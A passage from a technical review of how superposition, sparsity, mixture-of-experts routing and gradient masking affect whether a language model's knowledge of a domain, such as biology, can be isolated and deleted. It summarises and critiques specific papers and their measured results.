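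Elhage and colleagues concluded that their change might make some features clear by "hiding" others, and that someone who looked only at the activations before normalisation could wrongly believe they understood everything. They later warned that the blind test was weak, because a neuron's strongest responses reveal little about its weaker ones, especially when training encourages the strongest ones to look clean.

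This experiment shows superposition moving. The features appear to be dropped without normalisation, but with it they apparently survive in small activations. The same test would be useful for modules, because a block that handles biology strongly could still handle history weakly.

### Closing off the small activations

A stricter version of the idea sets small activations to exactly zero. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained five-layer language models on children's stories, keeping only the $K$ most active neurons in each MLP layer for each token. Their main model had 8,192 neurons per MLP layer and $K = 8$.

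A language model scored the sparse model's neurons by describing what each one responds to, then using the description to predict which new examples would activate it. Accuracy was 0.87, compared with 0.5 for guessing, 0.61 for a dense model with the same loss, and 0.67 for a dense model with the same number of neurons. The gain therefore came mostly from sparsity rather than width.

Width still paid for it. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the dense model with the same loss. Across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues fitted the loss as

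$$L = 1.70 \cdot M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015}$$

where $M$ is the number of MLP neurons divided by the width of the residual stream. According to this formula, cutting the active neurons from 64 to eight leaves the loss unchanged if the layer becomes about 2.3 times as wide.

They also did the reverse, training a dense layer to imitate the sparse one. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. Because the sparse neurons were known in advance, this is unusually direct evidence that a narrower, denser layer stores the same functions in superposition.

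Superposition therefore falls in the neurons. The residual stream is different because it has only 256 dimensions, and each layer's 8,192 neurons all write into it. Shi and colleagues prove a lower bound on squared overlaps, which implies that the typical overlap between two neurons' output directions must be at least 0.06, even with the restriction on activations.

The model is also a useful test of tools for counting features. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of one layer and gave it the correct number of directions. On average, the closest learned direction had a cosine of 0.47 with the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to predict the layer's output from its input, reached 0.71. A researcher who uses such a tool to decide whether a block contains superposition could easily get the wrong answer.

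### Setting most of the weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI applied a similar restriction to the weights themselves. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also set all but about a quarter of the activations at each point to zero.

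Unlike the clusterability loss, this restriction covers the embeddings and attention matrices as well as the MLP layers, so almost no part of the network can keep dense connections. The one exception is a table of how often each token follows each other token, which the researchers deliberately left dense because its meaning is already clear. The restriction also differs from the clusterability loss in that it limits how many connections exist and lets training choose where to put them, rather than imposing blocks.

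Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small prediction tasks, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, and searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each one. To test a circuit, they replaced every neuron or channel outside it with its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models with a similar overall loss. Ablating a circuit's parts severely harmed performance on its task, so the model wasn't using another path.

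The circuit for quotation marks needs only nine connections. Two neurons detect that a quotation mark is present and which kind it is, and one attention head carries this information to the end of the string. The researchers predicted a mistake from their understanding of a second circuit, which counts nested brackets. The model averages its bracket signal over the whole text, so a long enough list dilutes the signal, and the model closes a nested list with too few brackets. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

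At a fixed total size, setting more of a model's weights to zero makes its circuits smaller but the model worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant makes the model better and its circuits smaller. But the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues have not scaled them past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They think such models are unlikely to ever match the most capable ones, because the hardware that trains large models is built for dense matrices.

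Even so, Gao and colleagues found that concepts in the harder tasks were often still spread across several neurons or channels that also had other functions. They suggest that a little superposition across small groups of neurons may be fundamentally advantageous, or that the models may just be too narrow. To simplify the bracket circuit, they deleted parts that looked redundant and scaled up the remaining ones. They warn that this step can hide superposition if used freely, so they first checked that a simple linear function of one part could replace the other with little loss.

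A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026), counted how many of the surviving weights have a meaning of their own. The researchers deleted one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, and the researchers tested the rule on ten other stretches of text. A weight passed only if the rule reliably accounted for most of the weight's effect and applied to no more than half of all positions.

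| Model | Nonzero weights that passed |
|---|---|
| Sparse Python model from Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same design and stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on stories, where the sparse model's rate is more than six times the dense model's. Among the sparse models' most influential weights, about a quarter passed, which still leaves most without a simple rule. Some of these probably belong to several circuits, but others may have a single function too complicated for a short rule about the surrounding words.

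The story models come from Drori (2026), which combines a sparse core with a dense output stage and recovers more of the performance lost to sparsity. This is a sensible compromise, but the restriction doesn't apply to the output stage, so the better performance could partly come from superposition there.

Of these penalties, weight sparsity has the strongest case for reducing superposition, because it prevents most ways of moving it elsewhere and visibly requires more width and computation. But the resulting circuits may not be separable modules. The four components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses nine. The six channels of the bracket circuit have 283, although a simplified drawing of the circuit needs only four. Deleting either set of components would also cut connections that other tasks may rely on, and the sparsity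 penalty doesn't favor grouping those tasks by domain.

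## Does sending inputs to separate experts avoid the problem?

A sparse transformer has fewer connections, but training still decides which tasks use the same neurons. A mixture of experts instead limits which neurons run on a given token. It replaces each MLP layer with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The router multiplies the token's activation vector $x$ by a matrix to get a score for every expert. The layer's output is a weighted sum over the $k$ experts with the highest scores:

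$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

Here $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i(x)$ is its weight, which depends on the expert's score. Developers use the design mainly to save computation. OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model, has about seven billion parameters but uses about one billion of them per token.

If the router sent biology texts to one group of experts and history texts to another, each group could be a separable module.

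### What routing does to interference

Two features interfere only if the network reads them from the same activations. If only one expert runs on each token, features in different experts cannot interfere. A table of the overlaps between all pairs of features can have large entries anywhere in a dense layer, but in a routed layer it is block-diagonal, with one block per expert and zeros elsewhere.

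The drawback is that an input may need features from two experts. In the earlier example, biology and history have two features each, every feature is active in a fifth of its domain's texts, and the layer has two neurons. Suppose each neuron is an expert, and the router runs one expert per text.

- If each expert holds one domain, its two features interfere whenever both are active, and the cost is about 0.013, as before.
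- If each expert holds one biology feature and one history feature, nothing interferes. But when a text contains both biology features, the network loses the weaker one, because the expert that holds it doesn't run. The cost is $0.04/6$, or about 0.007.

The best layout therefore still mixes the domains. It is also worse than the mixed layout in a dense layer, which loses nothing because both neurons always run.

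### Fewer features per dimension

In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) rebuilt Elhage and colleagues' toy model with experts. Each expert is a small autoencoder with its own weights and biases, and a learned router picks which experts reconstruct the input. The main comparison used 100 equally important features and 20 hidden dimensions. The dimensions either formed one dense network or were split among four, ten or 20 experts, with one, two and five experts running per input, respectively.

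The dense network represented the most features per dimension. As the number of experts increased, features per dimension fell towards one, the point at which superposition is unnecessary.

Part of that fall may come from how Chaudhari and colleagues calculated the number. Their formula takes a weighted sum over experts and divides it by $k$, the number of experts that run per input. They describe the weights both as the probability that an expert runs and as its average share of the output. Dividing by $k$ is correct if the weights are probabilities, which add up to $k$. If they are shares, which add up to one, the division alone would cut the figure for the 20-expert network to a fifth. The division doesn't affect the comparison between the dense network and the four experts, because only one of the four runs at a time.

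The experts had cleaner features but reconstructed their inputs less accurately. Their reconstruction loss was higher than the dense network's at every level of sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. Chaudhari and colleagues explain that the dense network uses superposition to represent more features in total, whereas the experts tend to stop at about one per dimension. Much of the reduction in superposition therefore comes from the experts leaving out the features that would require it.

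With enough experts, a model would not have to drop any features. Chaudhari and colleagues describe a construction with a separate expert for every combination of features that can be active together, so that each expert has enough dimensions to represent its few features at right angles to one another. With 100 features and five active at a time, this takes about 75 million experts.

They also looked for the sharp borders that Elhage and colleagues had found between ignoring a feature, packing it with others and giving it its own dimension. Their dense networks, with two or three features, had these borders. With several experts the changes became gradual, and at feature sparsities between roughly 0.48 and 0.7, neighbouring settings produced a mixture of all three outcomes. Adding experts therefore reduces superposition gradually, with no threshold at which it disappears. In a larger test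 with 100 features and ten experts of ten dimensions each, 461 of 1,000 trained experts had no feature free of superposition.

### Cleaner neurons in language models

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in 12 language models, six dense and six with experts, using 58 concepts that included parts of speech, LaTeX fractions and function calls in code. For each concept they picked the $k$ neurons whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without it, and trained a simple classifier on those neurons alone. (This $k$ is unrelated to the number of active experts.) If one neuron is enough, the concept probably has its own neuron, whereas a concept that needs dozens is spread out.

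Experts did better than dense layers in nearly every comparison. The gap was widest at one neuron, where the experts' scores were often close to perfect. Models with sparser routing had cleaner neurons. Mixtral-8x7B, which runs two of its eight experts per token, did worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs eight of 128. OLMoE also beat OLMo-7B, a dense model that uses seven times as many parameters per token. Herbst and colleagues take this as strong evidence that routing, not capacity, makes the difference.

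However, the test favours the experts. A dense neuron has to recognise a concept among all kinds of tokens, whereas the classifiers for an expert were given only tokens that the router had sent there. Suppose a neuron in an expert responds to both closing brackets and French articles, but the router sends French to other experts. The neuron then appears to have one meaning, and in practice it does, but only because the router never sends it French. Testing the dense models on the same filtered tokens would separate the router's effect from the neuron's own selectivity.

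The filter can also inflate the scores directly. Herbst and colleagues balanced the tokens with and without each concept before filtering them by expert. An expert that specialises in a concept will receive mostly tokens that have it. If 90% of them do, a classifier that labels every token as having the concept gets an F1 score of 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

They also reported the best score from any layer, and for routed models from any expert in any layer. Models with sparser routing therefore had more chances to score well:

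| Model | Experts active per token | Components to choose from | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | dense | 32 | 0.35 million |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 256 | 3.7 million |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 1,024 | 1.0 million |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6,144 | 4.7 million |

OLMoE also has three times as many MLP neurons as OLMo-7B, so the comparison doesn't hold width constant. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, extra neurons helped much less than sparse activation, so width is probably not the whole explanation. The effect is likely real, since it is consistent with the toy network results, but smaller than the scores suggest.

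### Experts specialise in tasks

A neuron with one meaning can still be used in every domain. To find out what whole experts do, Herbst and colleagues collected the passages where each expert changed the residual stream most, had a language model describe each expert's passages in one sentence, and tested the description on new passages. Most descriptions scored above 0.8.

Herbst and colleagues found that experts rarely specialize in a subject. One expert in the model OLMoE completes chemical and biological word endings, such as the "amine" in "glutamine", and another closes LaTeX brackets. An expert in another model, ERNIE, continues phrases after "and" or "or". The closest to a subject specialist is an expert that handles patents and legal documents. They conclude that experts are fine-grained task specialists, and compare the model to a toolbox.

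Papers in biology and other subjects use all of these tools. Deleting the bracket expert would therefore hurt the model's performance on both biology and physics, even if each neuron in that expert represented only one feature. Removing biology alone would require finding the parts of many experts that only biology uses, which is the same problem as in a dense layer with shared features.

Herbst and colleagues also measured specialisation without descriptions. They grouped the vocabulary into between ten and 5,000 clusters and measured how far the words each expert promotes differ from its layer's average. In late layers the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with ten. Finer groupings tend to give larger differences anyway, because merging clusters can only hide them, so the modest difference at ten clusters is better evidence against broad domain experts than the increase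 at 5,000.

An expert's narrow job may be only part of what it does. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) used sparse autoencoder features to predict which experts the router picks in OLMoE and in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. They sorted the 20 most predictive features for each expert into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert covered a single topic, its features would fall into one cluster or a few neighbouring ones. On average, an expert's features fell into 10.8 clusters in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, compared with about 16.6 for features assigned at random. One expert handled both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs".

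Lasy and colleagues give two explanations. The first, shown in the worked example, is that mixing unrelated topics in an expert reduces interference. The second is load balancing, an extra term in the training loss that spreads tokens evenly over the experts so that all of them are used. If each training batch contains only a few documents, this term pushes tokens from the same document into different experts, which prevents a domain from concentrating in one expert.

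These results fit with those of Chaudhari and colleagues, since an expert can represent each of its features cleanly and still hold features from unrelated domains. They are harder to reconcile with the high scores of Herbst and colleagues' descriptions. When Lasy and colleagues tested that method under stricter rules, it scored 0.31 on OLMoE and 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.60 and 0.49 for their own method. Herbst and colleagues' scores were higher partly because they tested their descriptions on the passages where an expert had its strongest effect. The strongest cases make a component look simpler than it is, as with the activation function that hid features in weak responses.

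### What the experts share

Routing divides only the MLP layers. The embeddings, the attention layers and the residual stream still serve every domain.

The 64 experts in one OLMoE layer have 65,536 neurons in total, all writing into a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. A lower bound proved by Shi and colleagues implies that the typical overlap between two of the neurons' output directions is at least 0.02. Only eight experts write for any one token, which keeps most of the outputs apart at first. But attention copies information between tokens, so the outputs of experts that never ran on the same token can still end up in the same vector. The block-diagonal table therefore describes only the inside of a layer.

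The main studies did not directly measure superposition in these shared parts. Chaudhari and colleagues' toy network has no attention or residual stream, and Herbst and colleagues probed only neurons inside experts. Lasy and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They trained sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features, 16 times the width of the residual stream, to reconstruct the activations of four OLMoE layers, and the reconstructions left between 0.7% and 22% of the variance unexplained. But the researchers chose the number of features, so it is not a count of what the model represents.

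The router chooses experts using the same shared activations. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) proves that because the router is a linear map, tokens with similar activations must get similar scores and therefore similar experts, and confirms this in five models. Biology and history can therefore go to separate experts only if the residual stream already separates them in directions the router uses.

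Often it doesn't avoid the problem in the way people would expect. The experts used for different models' answers to the same maths question overlapped by about 60%, no more than those used for answers to different questions. In some deep layers, the model used almost identical experts to read prompts on unrelated subjects, and differences appeared only when it began to write. Someone who chose "the biology experts" by watching the model read biology questions could therefore choose the wrong ones.

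### Deleting experts

In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) built models with 262,144 experts in every layer, so that each could be very narrow, then deleted experts and measured what the models lost. Storing that many experts separately would take too much memory, so Monet makes each one by combining one of 512 first halves with one of 512 second halves. The models performed slightly worse than dense ones of similar size. On eight benchmarks, the better 1.4-billion-parameter version averaged 47.8%, compared with 48.4% for the dense model.

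Park and colleagues assigned an expert to a domain if the router used it at least twice as often there as in any other domain. They then deleted one domain's experts at a time and retested the model on 14 subject groups of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Accuracy in the domain whose experts were deleted fell by 2.7 percentage points on average, with drops of 4.7 for biology, 5.5 for chemistry and 0.8 for law. Accuracy in most other domains changed by less than 1.5 points, though deleting the chemistry experts lowered biology accuracy by 2.4.

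These drops are hard to judge because the model's scores were low to begin with. At this size, Monet scored about 35% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The average drop is roughly a quarter of that 10-point margin.

The separation was much clearer for programming languages. Deleting the Python experts from a version trained on code lowered its success rate by 30.6 points on Python problems and by an average of 1.1 points on other languages. Deleting the PHP experts lowered the success rate on PHP by 26.6 points, and deleting the JavaScript experts lowered it on JavaScript by 9.1. Programming languages have distinctive vocabularies, so a router can tell them apart more easily than it can tell biology from chemistry.

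For comparison, Park and colleagues tested OLMoE, which has an ordinary number of experts. None of its experts met their standard for specialising in a subject, so they deleted the expert used most for each subject. Deleting biology's expert lowered biology accuracy by 1.7 points, while deleting chemistry's lowered it by 6.7.

Deleting an expert from Monet also leaves both of its halves in the model. Each half is shared by 512 experts, so deletion removes only that one combination. Park and colleagues measured accuracy right after deletion, but brief retraining might recover the lost knowledge from the remaining halves.

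An older design avoids this by giving each domain its own weights. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained language models on eight sources, such as medical papers and court opinions, with one expert per source in every MLP layer. Each document's label determined which expert processed it, so no router had to learn to tell the domains apart. Deleting an expert was meant to imitate a model that had never seen that source. Each expert has to learn its own copy of whatever the sources share, and the largest model had 7.0 billion parameters, compared with 1.3 billion for the dense one. The attention layers, which learned from all eight sources, stay in the model after an expert is deleted.

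### Training experts to keep to one domain

Labeling every document is expensive, and fixed domains can fit the data poorly. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) uses only the boundaries between documents. For each document, the router picks a pool of experts, and every token in the document must choose from that pool. Since a document usually stays on one subject, this pushes groups of experts to specialize by subject. *EMO* also balances load across many documents at once, because balancing over a few would spread each document's tokens across the experts again, the problem that Lasy and colleagues describe.

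EMO has 128 experts per layer, with eight active per token, and was trained on a trillion tokens. It roughly matched an ordinary mixture of experts trained on the same data, scoring 42.8% on MMLU compared with 42.4%, though it did a little worse on some other tests. When the researchers grouped tokens by the experts that processed them, the ordinary model's groups were prepositions, proper names and the like, while EMO's were subjects such as health, politics and film reviews. The early layers of both models showed little sign of subject areas.

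They then kept only the experts most relevant to each subject. With a quarter of the experts, EMO lost about one percentage point and the ordinary model lost more than ten. With an eighth, EMO lost about three points and the ordinary model about 15.

This is the strongest evidence that training can group experts by subject, but it doesn't show that knowledge of a subject is confined to its group. If the model still handles biology with only the biology experts, those experts are enough for biology. Other groups may still hold copies of the same knowledge, and the attention layers and the one expert that always runs serve every subject. Only ablating the biology experts would settle this. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest disabling biomedical experts, but report no such test.

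Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, did test deletion on models that had already learned the hazardous knowledge. They copy the experts that hazardous texts use more than general texts do, and add the copies to the trained model as new experts. During further training, hazardous texts can update only the new experts, and general texts can update only the old ones. Extra loss terms steer hazardous tokens towards the new experts and general tokens away from them. Then the developers delete the new experts.

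In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the deletion lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, by 48.4 points, while accuracy on MMLU changed by less than three. MMLU covers dozens of subjects, so a larger loss in ordinary biology could have little effect on the average.

Jin and colleagues found that the added experts didn't hold all the hazardous knowledge. Some remained in the original experts, and some in parts that this training never changes, such as attention. So after deleting the added experts, they repair the shared parts with a light application of RMU, a method that disrupts a model's internal activations on hazardous texts.

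The removal also held up better under further training. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the WMDP-Bio score of Jin and colleagues' model rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, while the best competing method's rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%. But in Jin and colleagues' procedure, the developer reattaches the hazardous experts for this training and deletes them again before release, so anything hazardous that the model relearns can collect there. The public version lacks these experts, so its score might rise more when someone fine-tunes it.

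Knowledge is also hard to remove from existing experts. According to *GRIP* (2026), standard removal methods often train the router to send questions about the unwanted topic to experts with little knowledge of it. The model then fails tests on that topic, but the experts that hold the knowledge are intact, and an attacker who can influence the router can reach them again. *GRIP* proposes restricting how training can change the router, so that removal has to act on the experts that hold the knowledge.

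Choosing the right experts doesn't solve the problem of shared knowledge either. In *SEUF* (2024), removing knowledge worked best when it changed a single expert. Changing one expert together with four shared ones, which run on every token, damaged the model's general ability more than changing six ordinary experts in the same layer.

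## Can gradient masks keep a domain in its own part of the network?

A router selects which weights run on a token, and only those weights learn from it. With gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced, the whole network can run on every input while the developer chooses which parts may learn from it.

### Masking the backward pass

Training on an example takes two passes. In the forward pass, the network computes its prediction. In the backward pass, the training algorithm works back from the error and calculates a gradient for each weight, which says how changing that weight would change the error. Gradient routing multiplies the gradients by a mask on their way back, and the mask depends on the example. For a component $v$ whose output feeds the components $u$, the rule is

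$$\frac{\widetilde{\partial} L}{\widetilde{\partial} v} = \sum_u \alpha_{vu}\, \frac{\widetilde{\partial} L}{\widetilde{\partial} u}\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary training. An $\alpha$ of 0 stops learning along that connection, and a negative $\alpha$ reverses the gradient that passes through it to the weights behind it. The forward pass contains no $\alpha$, so the masks don't alter the prediction.

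Cloud and colleagues first tried gradient masks on handwritten digits. An autoencoder stored each image as 32 numbers, and the masks let the digits 0 to 4 train only the top 16 and the digits 5 to 9 only the bottom 16. To see what the bottom half contained, the researchers trained an extra decoder on it without letting that training affect the encoding. The extra decoder reconstructed 5 to 9 well, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same image every time.

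The masks had help, however. The loss also included an L1 penalty, which charges for the size of the encoding, and a smaller penalty on correlations between the two halves. The extra decoder's error per pixel shows what each ingredient contributed:

| Training | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Masks and both penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Masks and the L1 penalty | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Masks only | 0.32 | 0.32 |
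| Masks only, with a separate main decoder for each group of digits | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Both penalties, no masks | 0.13 | 0.13 |

With masks alone, reconstructions from the bottom half were either useless for every digit or good for every digit, depending on how many main decoders the network had. The good reconstructions are consistent with the earlier experiment, in which an encoder trained only on 5 to 9 could also handle the other digits until a penalty made it specialise. So much of the separation comes from the penalty, and the masks make separation possible while the network learns all ten digits at once.

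A similar experiment on photographs from 100 classes also produced a split, but the classifier lost significant accuracy. In quick follow-up tests, the drop appeared to come from the masks, not the penalty.

### Expand, route, ablate

Cloud and colleagues used gradient masks in a three-step method for removing a domain from a language model. They used a transformer with 28 million parameters and a set of children's stories, and treated every story about trees or forests as data to forget.

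1. *Expand.* They added 64 new neurons to each of the first five layers.
2. *Route.* They trained on all the stories. On words typical of forget stories, the new neurons learned normally, while the original neurons in those layers got a mask weight as low as −0.75, so they partly unlearned. The weight depended on how much more common a word was in forget stories. "Tree" got the full treatment, "bird" got some of it, and "the" got practically none.
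3. *Ablate.* They deleted the new neurons and repaired the model with a few steps of training on 64 retain stories.

When every forget story had a label, a model trained from scratch on filtered data resisted relearning best. When some labels were missing, the routed model did better than filtering, both immediately after deletion and after retraining on 64 forget stories. However, routing raised the loss on retain stories, and the loss grew with the amount of data routed. Given an opening about a kind girl named Lily, one ablated model continued incoherently, writing that "she saw a sad boy sitting bald man sitting heart empty".

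For comparison, Cloud and colleagues also trained a model with one expert for labelled forget stories and another for everything else. When any labels were missing, deleting the forget expert made the model *better* at forget stories, because the other expert had learned from the unlabelled ones and was trained on far more data overall.

### Absorption

Gradient routing can handle missing labels because of absorption. Cloud and colleagues propose that labelled examples create features in the forget part of the network, and that these features also help predict unlabelled examples, because the forget part runs on those too. On this account, the remaining error is small, so there is little pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same features.

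The most direct evidence of this effect came from a 303-million-parameter model. During training, the word "California" could update only one coordinate of the residual stream in the middle layers. Afterwards, the words whose output directions lined up best with that coordinate included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", although the masks were never applied to those words. Adding a number to the coordinate made the model write about California.

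A small calculation shows why absorption is both useful and dangerous. Suppose the forget part contributes $f$ to the reading of some feature, the rest of the network contributes $r$, and the correct reading is 1. The error is

$$(1 - r - f)^2$$

and reducing it pushes $r$ and $f$ up at the same speed. If a fifth of the forget data is unlabelled, $f$ learns from all the data and $r$ from only a fifth of it. So $f$ rises five times as fast, and learning stops when the two add up to 1, at $f = 5/6$ and $r = 1/6$. Deleting the forget part removes five-sixths of the feature. Filtering would discard the labelled stories and let the unlabelled fifth teach the whole feature to the network, given enough training. In a real network the split is probably more lopsided, because weights in successive layers multiply and a path that already carries a feature gets larger updates.

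Suppose the feature is also useful for retain data, as grammar would be. If training on the labelled forget data has already brought $f$ close to 1, the error on retain data is also close to zero, so the retain part never learns the feature. Deleting the forget part then removes the feature for retain data too. The loss does not prevent this, because every split with $r + f = 1$ predicts equally well while the forget part is running.

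The virology experiment looks like a case of this. Deleting the chosen neurons at first hurt performance on general text even more than on hazardous text. Those neurons, 80 in each of the first eight layers, ran on every token, and training never required the other neurons to work without them.

The small gap that remained after repair and relearning extends beyond the labelled words. Leaving those words out of the measurement lowered the increase on hazardous texts only from 0.18 to 0.17. But the experiment had no comparison model that was given the same neuron deletions without routing, and relearning on two documents is a very mild test.

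### Training the rest to work alone

Shilov and colleagues changed the forward pass as well. Their version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer as the forget part and treats three kinds of data differently:

| Data | Forward pass | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget data | Whole network | Forget part only |
| Unlabelled or uncertain data | Whole network | Whole network |
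| Confidently labelled retain data | Forget part set to zero | Everything else |

The bottom row determines which part of the network keeps a shared feature. With the forget part switched off, the error in the small calculation becomes $(1 - r)^2$, so training pushes $r$ to 1. On all other data $r + f$ must still equal 1, which pushes $f$ to 0. The feature is then stored only in the part that remains after the forget part is removed. In principle, even a small share of retain data has this effect, but the change is slow and training may end before it is complete.

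SGTM also applies the mask at a different point. Cloud and colleagues blocked the gradient at a neuron's activation, which also stops earlier parts of the network from learning through that neuron. Forget data can still change the neuron's outgoing weights, because the gradients for those weights don't pass back through the neuron. Shilov and colleagues calculate every gradient normally and then discard those for the retain part.

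### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The main test of SGTM used a 254-million-parameter model trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. Biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the tokens, were the forget data. A random 10% of the other articles ran with the forget part of the network turned off, and the remaining 90% ran through the whole network.

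Shilov and colleagues compared the result with two filtered models. A weak filter dropped only biology articles, while a strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They expressed each loss as a compute penalty, which is how much less computation an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss. A 99% penalty means an ordinary model reaches that loss after 1% of its training.

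| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |

The filters have negative penalties on general knowledge because the filtered models used the freed training steps to train on more general articles. Elsewhere, Shilov and colleagues report SGTM's penalty as 6% instead of 5%.

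They conclude that SGTM offers a better trade-off, since at any given loss on the retained subjects, its loss on biology is higher than either filtered model's. The advantage comes from imperfect labels. A medicine article can contain a lot of biology, and under the weak filter all of it trains the whole network, while under SGTM some of it ends up in the forget part. But a developer who cared most about the model's general ability might still prefer the weak filter, which does better on everything except biology, where it falls a few points short.

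The 38% penalty on neighbouring subjects is the result most relevant to shared features. The general slowdown accounts for about five points, and the weak filter's 7% suggests how much harm comes from losing the biology articles. Most of the remaining penalty probably arises because knowledge shared by medicine and biology settled in the forget part or reached the rest of the network too slowly.

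Shilov and colleagues also measured the model before the deletion, and its penalty on biology was already 85%. The forget part had one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer, apparently too little to learn biology by itself. So the model had never learned most of the biology that the deletion seemed to remove. A looser version had 256 forget neurons and let biology data update the embeddings and the matrices that carry neuron outputs. Its penalty on biology was 30% before the deletion and 88% after it, which is better evidence that the deleted part held the knowledge.

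When trained on an even mix of biology and other text, the SGTM model needed 92 million biology tokens to return to an ordinary model's biology loss. A model that underwent RMU after ordinary training needed 13 million. Models trained on weakly and strictly filtered data needed 85 million and 92 million, respectively.

Some of SGTM's resistance could come from its being a slightly worse model. To check, Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models from earlier in training, when their general loss matched SGTM's. SGTM then needed about as many steps as the weakly filtered model, and its biology loss fell faster at first. They infer that SGTM had removed some of the knowledge only superficially. Its removal is therefore roughly as durable as never showing the model a biology article, and far more durable than RMU's.

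Both filters drop whole articles. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead. That would be a harder baseline for SGTM to beat, because it could keep most of a medicine article and drop only the biology.

### Leakage

To measure how much unlabelled forget data teaches the surviving weights, Shilov and colleagues needed forget data they could identify perfectly. They trained models on children's stories in English and a Spanish translation, with Spanish as the forget data, and deliberately left some of it unlabelled. They then trained ordinary models on the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish, and looked up how much Spanish would produce the loss that SGTM had after deletion:

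$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens SGTM saw}}$$

In one run, the surviving part of the network learned as much from 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000, a leakage of 0.7%. Filtering always has a leakage of 100%. For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and it fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

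These figures probably overstate how well the method works. After a deletion, a model may give Spanish words extremely low probabilities, which raises the loss without showing that the knowledge is gone. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other bilingual results but not in the leakage measurements, because they wanted fewer settings to tune. English and Spanish also have largely different words, so they overlap much less on the surface than biology and medicine do.

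Shilov and colleagues also used the bilingual model to test absorption itself. They passed Spanish and English stories through it with all masks off and measured how strongly each language would update each part of the network. Spanish updated the forget part much more strongly than English did, as expected if absorption occurs, but the rest of the network received updates of similar size from both languages. The researchers suggest that the direction of the updates, which they did not measure, must also matter.

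### Which side keeps a shared feature

The largest follow-up, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), introduces a method called GRAM. GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive domain to every MLP layer, next to a core that always runs. It makes the treatment of shared features adjustable through one probability, which controls how often a domain's data may also update the core and the other shared weights.

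They varied this probability in a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories covering 44 core topics and four removable ones. The scores are compute ratios, where 1 means the model does as well as an ordinary model and 0.5 means it does as well as that ordinary model did halfway through training.

| | Shared weights never learn from removable topics | Shared weights always do |
|---|---|---|
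| Core topics | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Removable topic, module on | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| Removable topic, module off | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| The same, after relearning | 0.78 | 0.97 |

Training on stories about aliens also helps a model with other stories. If gradient masks stop the shared weights from learning from the alien stories, performance on the core topics suffers. If the masks let the shared weights learn from them, deleting the module removes little of the model's knowledge of aliens, and relearning restores nearly all of what was removed.

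Even in the left column, the model without the module scores 0.69 on topics that never updated its shared weights. In the main comparison, filtered models that had never seen a topic scored 0.78 on it. Most of the ability to write about a removed topic therefore comes from features that the model learns from other stories, and the masks don't move those features.

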